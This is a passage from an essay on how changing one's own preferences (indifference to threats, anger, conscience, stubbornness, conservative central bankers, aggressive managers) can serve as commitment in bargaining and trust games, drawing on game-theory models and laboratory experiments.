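The drug does more than it needs to, because indifference to the threatened harm would have been enough. Suppose a threatener demands something worth 5 to its victim and will otherwise inflict a harm of 20, losing 1 itself in the process. The victim gives in, because losing 5 is better than losing 20. If the victim changes so that it gives the harm only a fraction *w* of its original weight, it will refuse whenever 20*w* is less than 5, which means whenever *w* is below 1/4. A threatener that knows this expects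 to gain nothing from the demand and to lose 1 by carrying out the threat. It does better not to make the demand, and the victim keeps both the 5 and whatever the threatener would have harmed.

As with deterrence, the change can fail. If a share *q* of threateners go ahead anyway, the victim loses 20*q* on average by its original preferences, compared with the 5 it would lose by always giving in. Indifference is better than giving in only if *q* is less than 1/4. In general, *q* must be less than the loss from giving in divided by the loss if the threat is carried out. An agent facing a small demand backed by a terrible threat should therefore be much surer that its indifference will deter threats than one facing a large demand backed by a mild threat.

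Indifference also has side effects that a taste for revenge does not. A father who no longer minds whether his children die won't give in to a kidnapper, but he also won't pull them out of the way of a car. The drug in Parfit's story wears off, which limits the damage. A more selective change would be to go on caring about the children and come to hate giving in to threats. In the numerical example, the victim would refuse if giving in carried an extra penalty of more than 15. This preference has no effect when the children run into the road, but the agent has to be able to tell a threat from an ordinary offer, which Miller and colleagues found hard to define. (Another approach is to give threateners something harmless to aim at.)

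Parfit used the robbery to show that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality* (2001), he returned to the subject, arguing that it may be rational to become someone who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore them when this disposition turns out to be disastrous.

A preference for refusing can also help when nobody has made a threat. Schiller borrows an example from a game theory textbook in which Big Monkey chooses whether to climb for food or wait, and Little Monkey then makes the same choice. If Big Monkey waits and Little Monkey climbs, Big Monkey gets 9 and Little Monkey gets 1. If both wait, both get 0. If Big Monkey climbs, Little Monkey does best to wait, and each gets 4. Big Monkey waits, because it knows Little Monkey would rather climb for 1 than get nothing.

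If Little Monkey acquires a dislike of climbing that lowers its payoff from climbing by 2, it will wait even if Big Monkey waits too, because climbing would give it -1. Big Monkey sees this and climbs, which raises Little Monkey's payoff from 1 to 4.

### Rejecting a low offer

Economists usually study refusals with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the suggestion. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. The game has the same structure as the attack game, with a low offer in place of the attack and a rejection in place of the retaliation. A responder who wants only money will accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who knows this will offer almost nothing.

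Suppose the responder comes to dislike getting less than the proposer. In a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), someone who gets less than the other person values an outcome at their own share minus *a* times the gap between the two shares. If the responder's share is *s*, the proposer's is 1 - *s* and the gap is 1 - 2*s*. Accepting is then worth *s* - *a*(1 - 2*s*), while rejecting is worth 0 because nobody gets anything. The responder accepts an offer below one half only if *s* is at least *a*/(1 + 2*a*).

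When *a* is 1, the lowest acceptable share is 1/3. A proposer who knows this offers 1/3, and the responder accepts. The responder is no better off by its adopted preferences than if it had rejected the offer, because the gap of 1/3 between the two shares cancels out the 1/3 it receives. But it has gained a third of the sum by its original preferences, which were for money alone.

A stronger dislike raises the threshold, but never to one half. When *a* is 4, the responder rejects any share below 4/9. An equal division leaves no gap to resent, so a responder who wanted more than half would need a different preference, such as the aversion to taking less than $80 out of $100 that Miller and colleagues describe.

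Experiments leave little doubt that many people have preferences of this kind. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers on the ultimatum game. On average, proposers offered 40 percent of the money and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. Responders rejected fewer offers when the offered share or the total sum was larger.

If every responder had an *a* of 1 and every proposer knew it, proposers would offer a third and nobody would reject. The average offer is higher, which may partly reflect proposers' sense of fairness as well as their fear of rejection. The rejections suggest that responders differ and that proposers can't tell exactly how little each one will accept. A rejected offer is the counterpart of failed deterrence, because it leaves the responder with nothing. These experiments show that people will give up money to refuse an unequal split,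 but not that anyone chose to have that preference.

Anger is one source of a preference for punishing or refusing. In *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining*, Fabiansson and Denson found that angered participants rejected more offers than a control group when they bargained with the person who had angered them. They also made that person less fair offers. Anger therefore gives others a reason to treat an angry responder well, but it can also make the angry person a worse partner when making the offers. In a second experiment, distraction and reappraisal (thinking about the provocation differently) both reduced anger, but only reappraisal kept it down for the whole negotiation.

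### The value of no deal

In the ultimatum game, the responder can only accept or reject an offer, but in most negotiations both sides can make proposals until they agree or give up. The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict the result. Each side's gain is the payoff it receives from a deal minus the payoff it would get without one, and Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two gains.

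Suppose two agents bargain over 1 unit, each values a share in proportion to its size, and each gets 0 if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the split that maximizes the product of their gains over no deal. If one agent receives *x*, this product is *x*(1 - *x*), which is greatest when *x* is 1/2. Now suppose this agent comes to value no deal at *d*, perhaps because it takes pride in walking away. The product becomes (*x* - *d*)(1 - *x*), which is greatest when *x* is (1 + *d*)/2. An agent that values no deal at 0.2 gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, because it minds failure less and so concedes less to avoid it.

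By the agent's original preferences, the extra 0.1 is a gain, but no deal is still worth 0. Suppose the agent raises *d* to 0.8, which gets it 0.9 of the unit if the other side has no outside offer. If the other side has an outside offer worth 0.3, it will give up at most 0.7. The agent would have received 0.35 with its original preferences, but with its adopted ones it rejects everything the other side would accept and gets nothing. Raising *d* to 0.8 therefore gains the agent 0.4 when there is no outside offer and loses it 0.35 when there is one, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an outside offer is below about 53 percent.

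*Economics and Evolutionary Psychology* describes how a bargainer might get around this kind of deadlock. A buyer committed to refusing unusually high prices will lose the sale when the seller's costs are too high for the usual price. The seller can offer to show the buyer those costs, to prove that the reluctance to sell at the usual price is genuine and not a bargaining tactic. The article suggests that this is why people expect a seller or buyer to justify any departure from past prices, an expectation economists tend to find wrongheaded.

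An agent's attitude to risk also affects its share. A risk-averse agent prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. Suppose an agent values a share *x* at the square root of *x*, so that a guaranteed quarter of the unit is worth as much to it as a coin toss for the whole. If the other agent is risk-neutral, Nash's solution maximises the square root of *x* times (1 - *x*), and the risk-averse agent gets only 1/3. It gets less because the possible loss from a breakdown matters more to it than the possible gain from holding out for a larger share. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981) proved more generally that an agent gains when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

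A risk-neutral agent should therefore not become risk-averse before bargaining, while a risk-averse agent could gain by becoming risk-neutral. In the example, its share would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, which is better by its original preferences too. Crawford and Varian (1979) reached a related conclusion about bargainers who can misreport their preferences. When two bargainers divide a single good and can claim to be risk-averse or risk-neutral, but not to enjoy risk, each does best to claim neutrality whatever the other claims, so they split the good equally.

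Becoming risk-loving wouldn't raise the agent's share further in this example. Suppose the agent valued a share *x* at *x*². It would then prefer a coin toss for the whole unit to a certain half, while its risk-neutral opponent would be indifferent between them. If they can agree to gamble, Nash's solution is the coin toss, which gives the agent half the unit on average. By the agent's original, risk-neutral preferences, this is worth the same as an equal split.

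### Threats that create their own motive

An agent already prone to anger may be able to give itself a reason to punish just by making a threat. On most accounts, a threat cannot do this. In Schiller's example, Wedge tells Biggs that she will punch him if he takes the last slice of pizza. Schiller thinks her threat can be credible if she seems to enjoy violence or lack self-control, or if she has a reputation to build for future disputes. In each case, she is describing a motive she already has or is pretending to have.

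In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) propose that making a threat can help produce the motive to carry it out. In one version of their game, the first mover can share, which gives her $7 and the second mover $13, or she can grab. If she grabs, the second mover can accept, which gives him $3 and her $17, or he can punish, which leaves both with nothing. If he cared only about money, he would accept the $3, so she would grab.

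In their model, frustration is how far the best payoff a person can still get falls below the payoff they expected. A frustrated person wants to hurt the other player. The value of an outcome to that person is their own money minus θ × frustration × the other player's money, where θ measures how prone they are to anger. Suppose the second mover expected the first mover to share, which would have given him $13. If she grabs, he can get at most $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting would leave her with $17, so it is worth 3 - 170θ to him. Punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if θ is more than about 0.018. If he had expected her to grab, he would feel no frustration and would take the $3.

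There are therefore two equilibria when he is prone enough to anger. In one, both players expect her to share, and he would punish her if she didn't. In the other, both expect her to grab and him to accept. A threat can move them to the first. If she believes it, and he believes that she does, he will expect her to share. If she then grabs, he will be frustrated and will want to carry out the threat.

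The threat changes the second mover's expectations but not his underlying tendency to anger. Because those expectations determine whether he prefers punishing to accepting, the threat can make him want to punish when he otherwise wouldn't. A threat can't have this effect on a perfectly calm person, whose θ is 0.

Dufwenberg and colleagues show that, as long as neither player chooses at random, their model has no equilibrium in which a threat backfires by making the first mover angry enough to grab in defiance, and the other player then punishes her. If he expected her defiance, it wouldn't frustrate him, so he wouldn't want to punish her.

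In an experiment testing the theory, 294 participants at Virginia Tech played 20 rounds against randomly matched strangers. Accepting a grab was worth between $1 and $5 to the second mover, depending on the round. Some rounds used a longer game, in which the first mover had to grab twice before the second mover could respond. In half the sessions, the second mover could send the first mover a short message, either before play in the basic game or after the first grab in the longer one.

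First movers shared in 58 percent of games in the sessions with messages and 41 percent in those without. This comparison doesn't depend on which players decided to threaten. The messages raised pairs' combined earnings by an average of $1.05, but second movers gained while first movers lost.

Just over half of the messages were threats. In the basic game, first movers shared 66 percent of the time after a threat and 46 percent after any other message. When they grabbed instead, second movers punished them 43 percent of the time after a threat and 18 percent after any other message. The pattern was similar in the longer game. First movers also reported that they thought punishment was more likely after a threat.

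Second movers were more likely to punish a grab if they had expected the first mover to share, which is the best evidence that frustration played a role. Someone who cared only about money, or only about how equally the players divided it, would have no reason to choose differently because of what they had expected.

The gap between 43 and 18 percent is harder to interpret because second movers chose whether to threaten. Those who described themselves as more willing to punish unfair offers sent more threats, so a threat may have reflected an existing motive to punish as well as creating one. The association between threatening and punishing remains when Dufwenberg and colleagues control for differences between participants, but a participant may have threatened mainly in the rounds when he already intended to punish.

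The paper is still a draft, and one of its results doesn't fit the theory easily. Second movers punished about 30 percent of grabs whether or not they could send messages. Dufwenberg and colleagues suspect that this comparison is misleading, because punishment can occur only after the first mover grabs, and messages change which games include a grab. They also asked second movers how likely they were to punish if the first mover grabbed. In the basic game, the average answer was 45 percent in sessions with messages and 38 percent in sessions without.

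The desire to punish also depended heavily on how much punishing cost. In the basic game without messages, second movers punished 65 percent of grabs when it cost them $1, but only 8 percent when it cost them $5. First movers seem to have anticipated this, since they shared 68 percent of the time in the $1 version and 8 percent in the $5 version.

Threats often failed to deter first movers, who still grabbed in about a third of the basic games in which they had received one. Both players ended with nothing in 15 percent of the games with a threat, compared with 9 percent of those with another kind of message.

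## Promises: preferring to keep one's word

An agent must keep its promise every time the promise works, whereas it never has to carry out a threat that works. Keeping the promise goes against the agent's original preferences at that moment, because otherwise it would not have needed to promise.

In the trust game, a truster decides whether to rely on a trustee, for example by paying in advance for a piece of work. If the truster does so, the trustee then keeps or breaks its promise to do the work. The payoffs are these:

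| Outcome | Truster | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| No trust | 0 | 0 |
| Trust, promise kept | 2 | 2 |
| Trust, promise broken | -1 | 4 |

A trustee that cares only about these payoffs breaks its promise, because that gets it 4 instead of 2. The truster foresees this and expects -1 from trusting, so it doesn't trust and both get 0. Promising more earnestly doesn't help, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

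Suppose the trustee acquires a conscience, so that breaking a promise brings guilt that lowers its payoff by *g*. Breaking the promise is then worth 4 - *g*, and the trustee keeps it whenever *g* is more than 2. A truster that knows this expects to get 2, so it trusts. By its original preferences, the trustee now gets 2 instead of 0. It gives up a further 2 each time it keeps its word, but without the conscience it would not have been trusted at all. Bostrom's agent that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal gains in the same way. The truster gains too, whereas an attacker loses when a defender becomes vengeful.

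The truster doesn't have to be sure that the trustee has a conscience. If the chance that it does is *c*, trusting is worth 2*c* - (1 - *c*), or 3*c* - 1, which is positive when *c* is above 1/3. But a truster who accepts this uncertainty may also trust a trustee without a conscience, who then gets 4, while one with a conscience gets 2. Suppose trusters trust a trustee with probability *s* if it has a conscience and *t* if it doesn't. The first kind averages 2*s* and the second 4*t*, so a trustee gains by acquiring a conscience only if that more than doubles its chance of being trusted.

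### Choosing to have a conscience

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), the economist Robert Frank asked whether the purely self-interested person of economic theory would make this change. His example is blushing. Although a blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, a known blusher has a great advantage when a deal requires trust, because others can believe what he says when his face stays calm. In Frank's model, people's tastes depend on how well those tastes solve commitment problems, and the tastes that emerge are very different from the ones economists usually assume.

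Honest and opportunistic people can coexist in Frank's model because honesty loses its advantage as it becomes common. In the trust game, suppose 80 percent of people with a conscience look honest and 20 percent of opportunists do too. If half the population has a conscience, then 80 percent of those who look honest have one, compared with 20 percent of those who don't. Trusters gain on average only if the chance that the other person has a conscience is above 1/3, so they trust only those who look honest. People with a conscience get 2 when trusted and average 1.6, while opportunists get 4 when trusted but average 0.8.

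If nine people in ten have a conscience, however, so do 69 percent of those who look shifty. Trusters then do best by trusting everyone, which gives opportunists 4 and people with a conscience 2. People with a conscience do better than opportunists only while they make up less than two thirds of the population, so if people tend to adopt whichever type is doing better, their share settles at about two thirds.

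Conscience is also hard to establish in a population where it is rare. If fewer than one person in nine has a conscience, even an honest-looking stranger is too likely to be an opportunist, so nobody trusts anyone and the first few people to acquire a conscience would gain nothing from it. This whole argument depends on people being able to spot a conscience better than chance, which experimenters have tested directly.

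### Gauthier's condition

The philosopher David Gauthier asked in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) how it could be rational to accept a moral limit on the pursuit of one's own interest. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) recounts that he began with the Foole, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who doubts that reason requires people to keep agreements when they would gain by breaking them. Hobbes relied on a powerful sovereign to enforce agreements, but Gauthier thought that people could hold themselves to their agreements.

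Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer does whatever serves its interests best in each situation. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate in return, even when it could gain by cheating them, but with no one else. If others could see an agent's disposition perfectly, constrained maximizers would cooperate with one another and refuse to cooperate with straightforward maximizers. If nobody could see it, straightforward maximizers would do better. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

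Let an agent's payoff be 1 if it exploits a cooperator, *u''* if both cooperate, *u'* if neither does, and 0 if it cooperates and the other exploits it. These run from best to worst in that order. Three probabilities then determine which disposition pays:

- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets an opportunist fails to see what the opportunist is, while the opportunist recognises it and exploits it.
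- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

Either kind of agent gets *u'* unless something better or worse happens. A constrained maximizer meets another with probability *r*, and with probability *p* they then cooperate and each gains *u''* - *u'*. With probability 1 - *r* it meets an opportunist, and with probability *q* it then loses *u'*. Its expected payoff is therefore

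*u'* + *rp*(*u''* - *u'*) - (1 - *r*)*qu'*

An opportunist can gain only by exploiting a constrained maximizer, so it expects

*u'* + *rq*(1 - *u'*)

The first is greater than the second when

*p*/*q* > (1 - *u'*)/(*u''* - *u'*) + (1 - *r*)*u'*/(*r*(*u''* - *u'*))

The first term on the right compares what an opportunist gains by exploiting someone with what cooperators gain from each other. The second is the loss from being exploited by opportunists, which grows as they become more common.

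Suppose *u'* is 1/3, *u''* is 2/3, and half the population is disposed to cooperate. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. If cooperators recognise each other 60 percent of the time and opportunists exploit them 15 percent of the time, a cooperator expects a payoff of about 0.41 and an opportunist about 0.38. If *q* rises to 20 percent, both expect 0.40. If only one person in ten were disposed to cooperate, *p* would have to be more than eleven times *q*.

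Gauthier's calculation leaves out some of the mistakes cooperators can make with one another. If each independently recognises the other 80 percent of the time, both do so in only 64 percent of their meetings. In another 32 percent, one cooperates while the other mistakes it for an opportunist and accidentally exploits it. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) adds accidental exploitation to the argument and examines what values the probabilities can take. He still finds the argument defective as an account of strategic choice, and thinks it can be said to apply only to a single agent entering a population of simple rule-followers who are not themselves rational agents. The formula takes *r* as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on what they all choose.

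Frank's person with a conscience prefers to keep a promise, while Gauthier's cooperator keeps it despite preferring the result of breaking it. The calculation is the same for both, because it depends only on how they behave and how others treat them. But Gauthier has to explain why an agent should stick to its disposition when the time comes, as he also does in his defence of carrying out failed threats.

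### Partners who learn from experience

The agents in these models need others to recognise them before they play. When the same two players meet many times, each can instead learn from the other's behaviour. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues simulated pairs of players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player occasionally tried a small change to its strategy and kept the change if it served its objective better. Selfish learners tried to raise their own payoff. The alternative learners aimed mainly to raise the pair's total payoff when the two players were doing about equally well, and to close the gap between their payoffs when they weren't.

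In each round, a player could give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other player 2. When two selfish learners played, only about 6 percent of runs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. When one player switched to the alternative objective, most runs ended with both cooperating. The changed player sometimes cooperates at a loss to itself, and learns to do so depending on what its partner does. Once cooperating becomes the partner's best response, even a selfish partner learns to cooperate. Because the changed player aims to close payoff gaps, its partner can't exploit it permanently.

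The changed player therefore does better by the selfish standard it gave up, without anyone reading its preferences. But its partner needs time to adapt. McAvoy and colleagues found that selfish learning still prevails when learners change their objectives about as often as they change their strategies. A trustee who will meet a truster only once needs another way to win trust.

### Why people keep promises

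Charness and Dufwenberg studied such a meeting at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). Player A could stay out, which left both players with $5, or go in. If A went in, player B chose whether to roll a die. Rolling gave B $10 and gave A a five-in-six chance of $12, while not rolling gave B $14 and A nothing. If A ended with nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had refused to roll or had rolled and been unlucky. If we subtract 5 from each average payoff, the game has the same form as the trust game, with (0, 0) for staying out, (5, 5) for a roll and (-5, 9) for no roll. A player B who otherwise cared only about money would roll only if not rolling caused guilt worth more than $4.

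In some sessions, B could first write A a message. This raised the share of Bs who rolled from 44 to 67 percent and the share of As who went in from 56 to 74 percent. Messages had a similar effect when staying out paid $7 instead of $5, raising the share of Bs who rolled from 25 to 49 percent. Messages from A to B made no significant difference, so the effect depended on letting the person who faced the temptation write.

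Both sides gained from messages, unlike in the later experiment on threats. The recorded choices in the $5 version imply that Bs earned about $9.60 with messages and $9.20 without, and that As earned about $6.30 with messages and $4.20 without, if each roll is counted as its average value to A of $10.

Across both versions, 79 percent of Bs who promised to roll would do so, compared with 33 percent of those who could have promised but didn't. Part of this gap may reflect who chose to promise, since someone already planning to roll loses nothing by saying so. Comparing sessions with and without messages avoids this problem.

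Charness and Dufwenberg explain the effect by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than they expected. If A thinks B will roll with probability τ, A expects $10τ on average, so B lets A down by that amount if he doesn't roll. B would then feel guilt equal to γ × 10τ, where γ measures his sensitivity to guilt, and he rolls if this is more than the $4 at stake. With a γ of 0.5, for example, B rolls only if he believes that A puts the chance above 80 percent. B knows that a promise raises A's expectations, so making one helps create his motive for keeping it. In threats, frustration provides the motive for following through.

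The players' guesses fit this account. In the $5 version with messages, Bs who rolled guessed on average that As had put the chance of a roll at 73 percent, while Bs who didn't roll guessed 45 percent. But the cause could run the other way, because someone who intends to roll for some other reason may assume that others will expect it.

*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separated the two possibilities by switching partners. In the experiment, 192 students in Jena, Germany, each played eight rounds, and no two met more than once. In each round, pairs exchanged short messages before learning which of them would choose whether to roll, with the same payoffs in euros. Most promised to roll. Vanberg then gave half of the choosers a new partner and let them read the messages this partner had received from someone else. The partners didn't know whether they had been switched,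 so a promise raised their expectations equally in either case.

Choosers who had promised to roll did so 73 percent of the time when they kept the same partner. After a switch to a new partner, they rolled 54 percent of the time if someone else had promised that partner a roll and 52 percent if no one had. Choosers thought the partner's expectations were nearly the same whether they or someone else had made the promise, at 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. A wish to avoid disappointing the partner would therefore not by itself explain why choosers kept their own promises more often. Vanberg concludes that people have a preference for keeping their own word.

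His experiment had only six sessions, which he treats as the independent observations in his main tests. The difference between 73 and 54 percent is significant at the 3 percent level. Expectations still predicted behaviour within each condition. Guilt aversion would imply this, but the same pattern would appear if people who intend to roll assume that others know it.

People may also keep promises in a laboratory because the experimenter is watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the 2006 experiment with a double-blind procedure designed to remove the influence of outside observers. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. Vanberg also ran a version without switching, in which communication raised the share of participants who rolled from 51 to 74 percent.

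However, a promise may need to be more than a ready-made statement to change behaviour. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let players send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and behaviour was much the same as when players could send no message. If people disliked breaking any promise equally, the ready-made ones should have worked too. Charness and Dufwenberg think these results mainly favour guilt aversion over a dislike of lying. Economists still disagree about how much each motive contributes.

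An agent choosing which conscience to acquire has a reason not to rely on guilt about disappointing others, because that guilt disappears if they expect nothing. In the trust game, a truster who expects a broken promise will stay away. Even a guilt-prone trustee who knows of this expectation would feel no guilt about breaking the promise, so the pair can get stuck without trust. A strong enough preference for keeping one's word avoids this problem because it makes the trustee reliable whatever the truster expects.

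### When circumstances change

An agent can also make itself too reliable. The economist Kenneth Rogoff examined this problem in central banking in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). He argued that a society can benefit from appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This is delegation, but society's preferences correspond to an agent's original preferences, and the banker's correspond to the ones the agent adopts.

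In a simple version of this trade-off, wages are fixed in advance, so each point of inflation above what people expected raises employment by one point. Society wants no inflation and employment 2 points above its normal level. Its loss is the square of inflation plus the square of employment's distance from that target.

Suppose the government promises zero inflation and people believe it. A banker who shares society's preferences will then choose inflation of 1, which raises employment by a point and cuts the loss from 4 to 2. People foresee this, so they don't believe the promise and instead expect inflation of 2, the rate at which the banker no longer wants to surprise them. Society ends up with inflation of 2 and no extra employment, for a loss of 8. It would have lost only 4 if the government could have kept its promise.

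If the banker puts a weight *w* on inflation, where society's weight is 1, expected inflation falls to 2/*w*. But the banker also becomes less willing to use inflation to offset shocks, such as a sudden fall in demand for workers, and lets through *w*/(1 + *w*) of the change in employment that a shock would otherwise cause. The table gives society's average loss when shocks of 2 or 4 points are equally likely to raise or lower employment.

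| Banker's weight on inflation | Expected inflation | Employment after a shock of -4 | Society's loss, shocks of 2 | Society's loss, shocks of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 2 | -2 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.67 | -3 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | -4 | 8 | 20 |

A banker who cares only about inflation is better for society than one who shares its preferences when shocks are small, but worse when they are large. In both cases, a banker who gives inflation a weight of 3 does better than either. Rogoff proved that, in general, the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

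In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff gives the example of a country that needs money to prepare for a war. Unexpected inflation would reduce the real value of its debts, but a banker who cares only about inflation would refuse to allow it, which could do great harm. In ordinary times, he writes, the legislature would complain about the banker and mean it, because once people have set their expectations, it wants more inflation than he allows. It would still reappoint him, because his presence keeps the next round of expectations low. The arrangement depends on the legislature being unable to take back control immediately.

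A written rule could in principle list the exceptions, but Rogoff doubts that lawmakers can foresee every kind of shock and warns that governments could abuse a vague emergency clause. A banker with a finite dislike of inflation doesn't need a list, because he weighs each case as it comes.

Other economists looked for a change in preferences with fewer side effects. In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Svensson shows that society does better with a banker who gives inflation the usual weight but aims for a lower rate, as long as changes in unemployment don't persist. In the example, the banker would aim for inflation of -2. Expected inflation would then be zero, and he would still offset half of every shock, for losses of 6 and 12. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* describes Lohmann's (1992) proposal to keep Rogoff's banker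 but let the government overrule him if it accepts a penalty. Policy then responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones.

Guilt can work like the cost of overruling the banker. Suppose that in one trust game out of ten, an emergency arises after the truster has committed itself, and keeping the promise becomes worth -10 to the trustee instead of 2. A trustee with guilt worth 3 keeps its word in normal times and breaks it in an emergency, so it averages 2.2 by its original preferences. The truster averages 1.7 and is still better off trusting. A trustee that could never break a promise would average only 0.8. Any guilt worth between 2 and 14 gives the trustee the same 2.2 average, but a trustee near the bottom of that range is easier to tempt. With guilt worth 3, it would break its word in normal times whenever doing so paid more than 5.

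## When both sides choose their preferences

A change of preferences that would help one agent can leave it worse off if the other side makes the same change. Economists have studied this most closely in firms, where an owner who cares about profit hires a manager to make daily decisions. By choosing what to reward, the owner decides which preferences guide the firm. John Vickers (1985) pointed out that when firms affect one another's sales, the firm that tries to maximize profit doesn't always earn the most. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987) worked out which rewards competing owners would choose.

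### Two owners and two managers

In this version of Lecouteux's two-firm example, the profit on each unit is 1 minus the firms' total output. If both managers care only about profit, each firm produces 1/3 of a unit and earns 1/9.

Now one owner hires a manager who enjoys production for its own sake and values each unit at 1/4 more than the profit it brings. Her taste has the same effect as the competitive firm's wish to beat its rival. She produces 1/2, and the rival's manager, who knows her tastes, cuts back to 1/4. The first owner earns the leader payoff of 1/8, and the rival owner earns 1/16.

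But the rival's owner can hire such a manager too. If each owner chooses the best taste for its manager given the other's choice, both choose a taste worth 1/5 per unit. Each firm then produces 2/5 and earns 2/25, which is less than the 1/9 it began with. The table shows the profits when each owner chooses between a manager with this taste and one who cares only about profit.

| First owner's manager | Second owner's manager | First owner's profit | Second owner's profit |
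|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | Profit only | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Likes output | Profit only | 0.124 | 0.071 |
| Likes output | Likes output | 0.080 | 0.080 |

Each owner earns more by hiring the manager who likes output, whatever the other does, so the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma. Their customers benefit, because the profit on each unit falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

An owner can use a contract to make a manager act as if she loved production. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners reward managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. Revenue ignores the cost of production, so the manager acts as if each unit cost less than it does. For example, if a unit costs 1, a contract that puts 80 percent of the weight on profit and 20 percent on revenue makes her act as if it cost 0.8. This has the same effect as a taste for production worth 1/5 per unit. For the commitment to work, the rival's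 manager has to know about the contract, and the owner must not rewrite it later. Fershtman and Judd expect managers to learn one another's incentives by competing repeatedly.

Lecouteux's theorem implies that the owners could choose preferences that lead back to the original equilibrium. Each owner could order its manager to make exactly 1/3, and if one did so, the other could do no better than to order 1/3 too. Fershtman and Judd accept that such orders would be possible if owners knew everything in advance. But owners write contracts before they know what demand and costs will be, and a manager with a fixed order can't adjust output after learning them. An owner therefore prefers a contract that leaves the manager free to adjust, and such a contract can also make the manager more aggressive.

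### Why competing on price reverses the result

The aggressive manager succeeds because her rival responds by competing less aggressively. But when firms compete on price, a firm that cuts its price leads its rival to cut too, while a firm that shows restraint encourages its rival to do the same.

Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each firm's unit sales equal 66 minus twice its own price plus the other firm's price, and production is free. If both managers care only about profit, each charges 22 and earns 968. One owner then hires a manager who dislikes making sales and counts each unit sold as a loss of 3. The new manager charges 23.60, and the rival's manager responds by raising his price to 22.40. The first owner's profit rises slightly, to 972, while the rival's rises to 1,004. If both owners hire such managers, each firm charges 24 and earns 1,008.

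When firms compete on price, both owners gain from changing their managers' preferences, and their customers pay higher prices. Fershtman and Judd conclude that owners in these markets will pay managers to keep sales low. According to Sklivas, delegation moves firms closer to perfect competition when they compete on quantity and closer to collusion when they compete on price.

The contrast also depends on which preferences an owner can give a manager. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) shows that the contrast disappears if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives. The outcome is then the same whether both managers set prices, both set quantities, or one sets prices and the other quantities. When demand is linear and each unit costs the same to make, owners have enough control if they can base pay on a weighted combination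 of their own firm's profit and the rival's.

### What owners do in practice

In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) tested the theory with two firms that competed on quantity. The participants who played owners could reward their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. Owners rarely chose the bonus, although the theory predicts that they would. Huck and colleagues consider the owners' choice rational, because the managers didn't respond to the contracts as the theory assumes.

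In the example, the aggressive owner, whose firm makes 1/2, earns more than 1/9 only if the rival makes less than 5/18, so the rival must carry out more than two thirds of the predicted cut from 1/3 to 1/4. If the rival doesn't cut back at all, the owner earns only 1/12.

In another experiment, Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzís and colleagues let owners choose between rewarding revenue and rewarding performance relative to the rival. Owners chose relative performance more often. Managers changed their output in the expected direction, but tended to produce more than predicted. Owners also gave managers more balanced goals than the theory recommends. So people respond to a rival's incentives, at least in some markets, but an owner can't count on the exact response that would make an aggressive manager worthwhile.

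Evidence from real firms is harder to interpret. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, describe a study of executive contracts that found rewards for revenue were more common in concentrated industries, but only where firms competed on quantity and only after a rule required them to disclose executive pay. This is what one would expect if owners used pay to influence rivals. But Potters and Yang warn that contract terms and the type of competition are often hard to measure, and that pay may affect competition as well as respond to it.

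### Two stubborn bargainers

The owners earn lower profits, but their firms still trade, whereas bargainers who both change their preferences can lose the whole deal. For example, suppose two agents bargain over 1 unit. Each can stay flexible or come to dislike getting less than 0.7 so much that it would rather have nothing. The payoffs in the table are measured by each agent's original preferences, with the row agent's listed first.

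| | Other stays flexible | Other becomes stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Become stubborn | 0.7, 0.3 | 0, 0 |

An owner wants an aggressive manager whatever the other owner does, but a bargainer wants to be stubborn only if the other is flexible. A stubborn bargainer gets 0.7 instead of 0.5 against a flexible opponent, but gets nothing against a stubborn one, where being flexible would have earned 0.3. Game theorists call the bargainers' situation Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

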